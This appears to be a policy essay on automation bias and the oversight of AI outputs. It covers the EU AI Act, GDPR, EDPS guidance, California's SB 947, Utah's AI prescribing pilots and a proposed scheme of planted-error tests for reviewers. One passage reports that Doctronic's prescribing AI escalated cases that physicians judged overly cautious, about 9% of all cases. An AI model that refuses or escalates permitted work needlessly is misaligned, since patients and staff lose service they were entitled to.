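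The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if they have reason to think that following those instructions may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They can otherwise organise their own resources as they choose, so the article does not specify, for example, how many applications a recruiter may review in an hour.

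### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

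Many older systems may remain exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only once its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same model are also exempt, so a bank could buy an unchanged 2027 hiring tool in 2029 without taking on any of the Act's oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption's effect will depend on which software updates count as significant changes, since few AI products go years without an update.

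The amendment also weakened a related duty, already in force, that required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They must now take measures to help their staff develop that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Proving that overseers are aware of their bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that mentions a cognitive bias. They find little in the legislative history to explain the choice. Their main criticism is that the Act places the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. When a bank uses software to rank job applicants, the software company designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bank controls how much training its recruiters get, how tiring their work is and whether anyone holds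 them responsible for mistakes. The company can warn recruiters about over-relying on rankings, but it cannot stop the bank from giving each of them 300 applications a day.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should therefore oblige deployers to address automation bias too, as far as they control its causes. This reading is plausible, because training seems inadequate if it leaves out the only bias the Act names. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so a deployer could dispute this reading.

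They also worry that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. Such a notice would probably achieve little, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial even though they had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article requires oversight to be effective, so authorities should ask whether a provider's measures worked. A provider whose measures did not work could face a substantial fine.

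Lack of awareness is hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. An authority could cite biased decisions as evidence that overseers were not aware, but a single decision rarely shows bias. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 30% of good applicants without the tool, and 50% when the tool wrongly ranks them low. If the low ranking never prevents a mistake that a recruiter would have made without it, it accounts for 20 of every 50 wrong rejections. The tool clearly biases the recruiters as a group, but any one of those rejected applicants would probably have been rejected without it.

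Sometimes people cannot agree on what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A recruiter who approves this list may have over-relied on the tool, or she may have reasonably decided that a difference of one person is not unfair. The provider's threshold is not enough to determine which, because European discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

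Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told and how long they took over each decision. Such evidence would probably expose only the worst cases, such as decisions made too quickly for a proper review, because an overseer can take longer and still not review a decision properly.

These problems mainly affect disputes about past decisions. An authority checking whether a bank's oversight works in general could ask how many wrong rankings its recruiters catch, but it would get a useful answer only if the bank had measured this.

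### How far the Act reaches the organisation

The Act's defenders can reply that other articles already impose duties on the organisation. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, and overreliance on a ranking is easy to foresee. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent staff and monitor the system. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring a system after they sell it, partly with data from deployers. An organisation that appointed an untrained reviewer and never followed up would break the law even if it had warned her about automation bias.

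The reply is convincing where it concerns the conditions of oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Under Article 26, a deployer that did the same with a high-risk AI system would struggle to argue that its overseers had the necessary authority. A bank that allowed its recruiters ten seconds per application might also struggle to show that they had the necessary support.

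The reply is weaker on results. The European Commission's text tells deployers to monitor how the AI system operates, but does not mention measuring how well people oversee it. Ordinary logs do not mark the errors that reviewers missed, so the bank could monitor its tool closely, keep every log for six months and still not learn what share of wrong rankings its recruiters catch.

Approval rates would not reveal this either. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether they were right to follow them.

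The best argument for a duty to measure detection rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14. If courts adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, recommending human review without evidence that it works will be risky for a provider. But this duty would fall on the software company, which cannot easily test the bank's recruiters. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on applying several articles, including 14 and 26, which could clarify whether a deployer's monitoring must cover its overseers.

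Under the Act, some systems in sensitive areas are not high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes this assessment itself. One qualifying condition is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can undermine that review, and that the Act sets no standard for it. A provider could therefore avoid the Act's oversight duties by assuming that human review will be effective.

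European data protection law may go further than the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the automated score was decisive in practice, even though a lender formally made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making decisions that count as automated under the GDPR.

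This test examines what an organisation does with an output, so it addresses organisational overtrust more directly than a duty to raise awareness does. But it concerns how much weight the output carries, not whether reviewers recognise errors. Recruiters who overruled the bank's tool often but at random might pass the test without being any better at catching the tool's mistakes.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

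The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to describing organisational overtrust. Its September 2025 guidance on human oversight lists 12 mistaken assumptions in three groups:

- **The technology:** the system will only operate in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand control to a person in unusual cases.
- **People working with the technology:** automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; operators have the means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.
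- **People's behaviour:** operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that suit the role.

The assumption most relevant to organisational overtrust is that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch errors. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Watson's providers relied on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system confidently.

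Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, illustrates the assumption about intentions. The system compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without doing so properly because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Warning these employees about automation bias would probably have changed little, because in the terms of the checking model they had a strong incentive not to check.

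The EDPS also reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to reduce bias and the other was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with the authority to override a discriminatory output may therefore choose not to.

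The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so the guidance shows that each assumption can fail but not how often. The guidance also barely covers people who reject good advice. In one passage the EDPS contrasts overreliance with "hesitation to override flawed recommendations", as if they were opposites, but in both cases the overseer leaves a wrong output uncorrected. The EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation, so a deployer that ignored the guidance would not necessarily break the law.

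### Corroborating dismissals in California

California takes a narrower approach, focusing on particular decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The California State Senate's press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described it as the first such law in the United States.

*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer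 may not use it for the decision.

This is more concrete than a duty to be aware of automation bias, because someone has to find supporting evidence and the law specifies what happens if she fails. The law also helps with proof. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

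However, the final law does not require the reviewer to look beyond the data that the system used. An earlier draft required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee's analysis also mentions a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. If such a system led to a dismissal, a reviewer who checked only the number of violations in the log would corroborate the error, but one who watched the footage might see the other car.

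The employer must also send the employee a written notice stating that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. An employer could easily put that statement in a template, much as the drafting tool for physicians added "was reviewed and edited by" to a message before anyone had read it. The notice may still help, because it must tell employees that they can ask for a description of their data, and they may spot errors the reviewer missed.

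The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be too low to give employers a financial reason to review carefully. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs $120. Based on the penalty alone, the review would be worth its cost only if skipping it carried more than a 24% chance of a penalty (120 ÷ 500). Lawsuits could cost employers much more, because plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. But a careless review may be hard to tell from a careful one, and the law does not require employers to measure how often their reviewers corroborate wrong outputs.

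### Automation bias in military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led statement from 2023, calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, including commanders as well as operators. The training should teach them a system's capabilities and limitations so that they can make judgements that suit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

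The Patriot cases show why the content of training matters, because the Army trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. Under the declaration, states should also test military AI rigorously. This would help reveal a weakness like Patriot's poor identification of friendly aircraft, but testing the equipment would not necessarily show how often its crews recognised a false alarm.

### Which errors the rules address

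The rules pay much more attention to overreliance than to the other two problems.

| Rule | Overreliance by a person | Unwarranted rejection by a person | An organisation's reliance on its reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Yes. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. | Not by name, though overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly. | Partly. Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no measure of this. |
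| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Indirectly, through competence, training and support. | Indirectly, in the same way. | Partly. Deployers must choose suitable overseers and monitor the AI, but have no explicit duty to measure what overseers catch. |
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Partly. It can apply when a person merely adopts an automated result. | No. | Partly. It concerns the weight of the output, not the quality of the review. |
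| EDPS guidance (not binding) | Yes. | Barely. | Yes. It warns against using oversight to excuse a poor system. |
| SB 947 (from July 2027) | Yes, for discipline and dismissal. | No. | Partly. Employers must be able to show that they followed the rules, but not that their reviewers catch errors. |
| Political Declaration (not binding) | Yes, through training. | Only as far as better understanding helps. | No explicit duty to measure it. |

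Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines do not gain power over decisions. They warn that this focus could also encourage providers to design systems that make overseers too sceptical. The deployer would then bear the consequences of the extra errors, which might also harm the people affected by the decisions.

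Whether this imbalance is a problem depends on the decision. Under SB 947, a reviewer who wrongly rejects an output leaves an employee in her job, which is usually much less harmful than wrongly dismissing her. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a cancer alert may do as much harm as one who accepts a false reassurance. The two errors can vary independently, so a hospital that reduced automation bias would still have to check whether its radiologists were dismissing correct alerts.

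## Measures for both levels and the evidence for them

A good test of a remedy measures its effect on both errors, because reviewers who become more suspicious may reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total, and several of the studies tested remedies aimed at individuals. There is less evidence for measures aimed at organisations.

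### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues compared three such functions. One made people decide for themselves before the suggestion appeared, another showed it only on request, and a third made people wait for it. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, with either a simple explanation or a statement of the AI's uncertainty.

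People with a forcing function relied on the AI significantly less when it was wrong than people with the simpler designs did. The groups performed similarly when the AI was right, so the extra caution did not noticeably lead people to reject more good advice. But participants trusted and preferred the simpler designs, so an employer might struggle to keep a forcing function in place.

The technique does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions in which 373 people judged the risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

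Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation can also make people stubborn. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), clinicians who saw the recommendation first became more accurate, but wrong recommendations influenced them more. Some of those who decided first stuck to their own judgement, while others came to trust the AI too much. Romeo and Conti report that this difference depended on whether the AI had agreed with the clinician's first assessment.

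This trade is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose deciding first reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow from 60% to 35%, but raises the share of right advice they reject from 5% to 15%. If the AI is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, as in the main mammography set, people follow 75 fewer pieces of wrong advice and reject 70 more pieces of right advice. If it is wrong in only 50, they follow about 12 fewer wrong pieces and reject 95 more right ones. Deciding first would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did about eight times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Experiments with error-prone AI may therefore make this forcing function look better than it would be in a workplace.

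Time pressure may also make it less useful for people to write down their own view before seeing the AI's. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time after seeing it, even though they had looked at the problem first. A physician with one minute per draft might gain little from this measure.

Karraz and Shahin argue that forcing functions may not help when an AI raises no alert. They imagine a system that misses 5% of lung nodules on chest X-rays, in a department where radiologists record their own assessment only before viewing a finding the AI has flagged. A missed nodule never triggers this safeguard. But this is a weakness of the department's rule, which could instead require radiologists to read every image before seeing any AI result. That would protect patients whose nodules the AI missed, but it would take up much of the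 time the AI was supposed to save.

### Explanations and counter-arguments

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In the checking model, such an explanation lowers c, the effort of checking. A drafting tool could do this by linking each statement about a test result to the relevant line of the patient's chart. A fluent paragraph about why the draft is suitable would give the physician more to read without making the draft easier to check.

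Other kinds of explanation have done worse. Romeo and Conti describe a mammography experiment with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped radiologists only when the AI was right and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, although overall differences between the groups were not significant. In another experiment they review, offering several types of explanation did not make people significantly better at detecting wrong recommendations.

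A tool can also prompt people to question its output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on people using AI to plan and draft documents. One concerned the assumptions behind the plan, and the other posed "what if" questions. People given only the assumption prompts judged most accurately whether the AI's work contained errors, followed by those given both kinds, those given none, and those given only the "what if" prompts.

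The assumption group also doubted sound work least often, but differences between groups on this measure were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore found no evidence that the prompts made people too suspicious, though it could not rule out a modest effect. Asking people to consider alternatives may be less useful than telling them what to check.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes two further tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters", meant to make users reconsider an AI's advice. It distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence against the system, from strong automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the system anyway. The two need different remedies, because a reminder to open the chart may help a physician who would otherwise not look, but not one who has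 seen the test results and still assumes the software is right.

### Training and warnings

The evidence on training is more mixed, partly because trained people often also differ from others in experience. Romeo and Conti report a study by Kücking and colleagues (2024) in which 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds with an AI's help. Those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations, but they may also have treated more wounds. An experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022) gives better evidence about cause, finding that non-experts who received knowledge about the subject of the task relied less on wrong predictions.

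Both studies concern knowledge of the work rather than of AI. This may be why the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial remained vulnerable despite their AI literacy course.

Warning people about AI errors can make them check more. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI dashboard for selecting job applicants. Participants who learned that the AI could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, which improved their decisions. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect on checking. Telling staff which answers tend to be wrong may therefore improve checking more than telling them that they bear the risk.

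But showing people a system's faults can lead them to undervalue it. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who saw the system's weaknesses first relied on it less and made fewer errors from overreliance than people who saw its strengths first, but they underestimated what it could do. Trainers could mix right and wrong outputs from the start and give people feedback on which are which, much like the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

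### Measures for organisations

Mitchell and colleagues list but do not test more than 20 measures to support people who oversee AI agents, many of them for employers. Their strongest argument for measures such as breaks, rotation and audits is that these do not depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

Mitchell and colleagues would also separate reviewers from anyone who gains from an approval. Some banks seem to recognise the problem. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals on which human factor most threatened their AI safety framework, in which automation bias came first with 34% and misaligned incentives second with 27%. But a reviewer who is independent of sales can still face a quota, so the separation has to cover her targets as well as her role.

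Rotating reviewers can lose useful local knowledge, a drawback that supporters of rotation may underestimate. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends rotating reviews between teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and bringing in outside experts who have not grown used to the system. But the security analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study corrected their tool partly because they knew how students connected to their university's network. An outsider would have been less used to the tool but might have accepted its uncertainty. Rotating people among tasks they already know would preserve more of this knowledge.

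In the table, "proposed" means that the people recommending a measure argue for it without reporting a test.

| Measure | Status | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval | Proposed | Robodebt staff processed notices without proper review when targets rewarded volume, but this is a case history. |
| Rotation and breaks | Proposed | People struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. This does not show that rotation improves AI review. |
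| Regular practice without AI | Proposed | Two colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill. |
| Limits on review volume | Suggested by the checking model | Seeing fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. |
| Senior sign-off | Reportedly in use at Amazon | Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than others, but still misrated more than half of those mammograms. |
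| A second reviewer | Tested on visual search | Searching in pairs did not improve detection of rare targets. |
| Payments with immediate feedback | Tested on puzzles | People rejected more wrong advice and followed slightly more right advice. |
| Audits of past decisions | Proposed | Audits can find errors that reviewers missed, but may not make reviewers more careful. |

Coney recommends planting known errors, and so do Mitchell and colleagues. Planting errors measures detection but might also improve it, because a steady supply of errors could keep reviewers alert. If so, the measured detection rate would apply only while the planting continued.

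### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review in stages. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. The app analyses the patient's medical history and a scan of their face, then chooses from eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

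A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards until about the 500th patient. After that, they check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes this sample as weekly, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

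Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm alert, says that the pilot can move to the next stage only if the AI's prescriptions match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stops". These are cases it should immediately pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the pilot's safety exclusions.

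These conditions are better than a fixed timetable, but 100 patients are too few to test them well. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100. The hard-stop condition may depend on even fewer cases. If five of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI misses one in five such patients on average, it has a 33% chance of catching all five (0.8⁵). Simulated patients could provide many more tests without putting anyone at risk.

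Agreement is also a kind of approval rate. If the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, it may influence them and raise the agreement rate. Having them write their own prescription first would give a fairer comparison. It would also help to record whether each disagreement concerned patient safety or a preference for one cream over another.

To estimate how many errors could go undetected in the final stage, suppose the app issues 200 prescriptions a week and physicians check a random 20, recognising every error they see.

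| Prescriptions with a serious error | Chance that a week's sample contains none | Weeks until a sample is 95% likely to have included one | Faulty prescriptions issued by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 82% | 15 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 150 | 30 |

The last column is the same in every row because about 30 faulty prescriptions must be in circulation before a 10% sample is 95% likely to include one. If physicians recognise only half of the errors, the number rises to about 60. Even after 52 consecutive weeks without a detected error, the error rate could still be about 0.3%, or 30 faulty prescriptions among 10,400. Checking monthly instead of weekly would not change these numbers if physicians still checked 10%, but they would find some errors later.

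Thirty faulty prescriptions may be tolerable here, since HealthDay reports that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same sample would be harder to defend for a dangerous drug. According to Cybernews, Nolla must also report adverse events within 24 hours, which could reveal serious harm sooner. But a patient whose cream doesn't work may never report it.

Utah has only partly separated the company from its reviewers. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the service, and ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also belongs to the physician team overseeing the pilot. But HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews, and the agreement provides for auditors vetted by the state.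 The agreement also prevents Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. In the checking model, that liability raises L for the organisation, which gives Nolla more reason to look for errors itself.

An earlier Utah pilot measured the AI's excessive caution as well as its errors. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions and passes doubtful cases to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in its first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious, or about 9% of all cases. These figures rest on the assumption that the physicians were right, so they do not measure how often the physicians were mistaken.

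Doctronic's pilot also sets its threshold separately for each drug class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class and then a random sample of about 10% of the rest. This prevents good results with common drugs from hiding poor results with rarer ones.

### A scheme for both levels

An organisation could combine these ideas by writing down what it assumes about its AI and its reviewers, then deciding in advance what it will do if the assumptions prove wrong. The scheme below illustrates this approach but has not been tested.

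At a hypothetical hospital, an AI drafts 10,000 replies to patients a month, and 4% of them contain a serious error. The executive who approves the tool records an assumption that physicians catch 80% of these errors, which would mean about 80 reach patients each month. The hospital also decides to tolerate physicians rejecting 10% of sound drafts. If each unnecessary rewrite takes five minutes, these rewrites take up 80 hours a month.

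| Level | Measure each quarter | Responsible | Result that triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Share of 200 planted errors that physicians catch | A quality team outside the department | 73% or less. Reduce each physician's volume or make errors easier to check. |
| Reviewers | Share of 200 verified, sound drafts that physicians reject as wrong | The same team | 15% or more. Show physicians which kinds of draft have proved reliable. |
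| Organisation | Serious errors in 1,500 randomly chosen replies that patients received | Auditors who report to the board | 20 or more. Add checks or suspend the tool for the kinds of message affected. |
| Organisation | The AI's error rate for each kind of message | The manager who runs the tool, with the auditors checking the figures | Clearly above the recorded assumption for that kind. Stop drafting those messages until the rate falls. |
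| Organisation | Errors that physicians catch but an automated check misses | The approving executive, on the auditors' advice | Very few. Consider replacing routine review with the automated check. |

The triggers allow for chance variation. With 200 tests, a result of 73% is clearly below 80%, and 15% is clearly above 10%. If physicians catch 80% of errors, the auditors should find about 12 missed errors in 1,500 replies, and would reach the trigger of 20 only about 2% of the time. If physicians catch only 60%, the auditors should find about 24, and would reach the trigger in roughly four quarters out of five.

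The quality team needs to know both how often physicians miss errors and how often they reject sound drafts before it can choose a remedy. Physicians who miss errors and rarely reject sound drafts may be approving almost everything, so giving them fewer drafts or planting more errors might help. Those who miss errors and also reject many sound drafts need better evidence on the screen or more knowledge of the subject, rather than a reminder to be careful. Those who catch nearly every error but reject many sound drafts may only need to see how accurate the tool has been, although their caution could be justified for messages in which an error would be dangerous.

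"Rejected as wrong" needs a careful definition because physicians also rewrite drafts to suit their style. Physicians could select a reason with one click when they reject or rewrite a draft, and a second physician could judge a sample of the rejected drafts without knowing the first physician's decision. The software must also hold back every draft with a planted error, even if a physician approves it, so that none reaches a patient.

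The organisational measures matter most for overtrust. Without them, a hospital that got a poor result would retrain its physicians but leave the volume of drafts and the assumed 80% unchanged.

### Cost, surveillance and gaming

The measurement scheme would take about 170 hours a quarter from other work, at three minutes per test and six minutes per audited reply, plus the time needed to write the planted errors and verify the sound drafts. Checking the hospital's 30,000 drafts already takes 1,500 hours, so the scheme would add at least 11% to that time. A small clinic would need almost as many tests for an equally precise answer, so it would probably have to share results with other clinics that use the same tool.

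Checking an AI's work can take more time than the AI saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall also pointed out that companies have a commercial reason to leave those hours out when they describe how well an agent works. An organisation should therefore count review time before deciding that a tool saves money.

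Staff may reasonably see planted errors and timed reviews as surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. Surveillance can also distort the data, as the psychologist Tara Behrend argued at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Behrend described surgical students who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI-based training system would record their mistakes.

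The hospital could reduce this problem by reporting results only for teams, as Coney suggests, and keeping them out of pay decisions. It would lose little useful information, since the test is too small to judge individual physicians. The hospital should also tell staff that some drafts are tests, even if it does not say which ones.

People may also game the measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, managers could plant obvious errors to make oversight look effective. The quality team should therefore base its tests on real errors that auditors have found, and include omissions.

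Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. Similarly, a manager who loses a bonus when auditors find 20 errors has a reason to argue that some were not serious. Auditors should agree on what counts as a serious error before they begin, and should not report to that manager.

### When to replace a human check

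People do not always improve an AI's decisions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that people working with an AI frequently do worse than the AI alone, as in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial. If reviewers rarely catch errors and often reject good outputs, keeping the reviewers may harm the people oversight is meant to protect. Anthropic's tester study suggests that manual approval can add almost nothing to an automated check.

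A fair test would give the physicians and the automated check the same outputs, some correct and some with planted errors. Suppose the check catches 170 of 200 errors and the physicians catch 120, including ten that the check misses. Removing the physicians would let those ten through, but might free hundreds of hours of their time. If all ten concerned drug doses, the hospital could have physicians continue to review messages about medication and leave the rest to the automated check.

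This would change the physicians' work as well as reduce it. Banks described a call centre where automating the easy calls left staff with difficult ones all day and made them more stressed. Physicians who reviewed only medication messages might tire sooner, so the hospital would have to measure their detection rate again after the change. It would also have to confirm that the law allows it to remove the human check.

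Hall expects companies to be tempted to remove people from the loop just to save money. A hospital that replaced its reviewers to save money could overtrust the automated check, just as it had overtrusted the reviewers. It would still need auditors who can recognise a bad reply without the AI's help, and those auditors would need regular practice to keep that skill.
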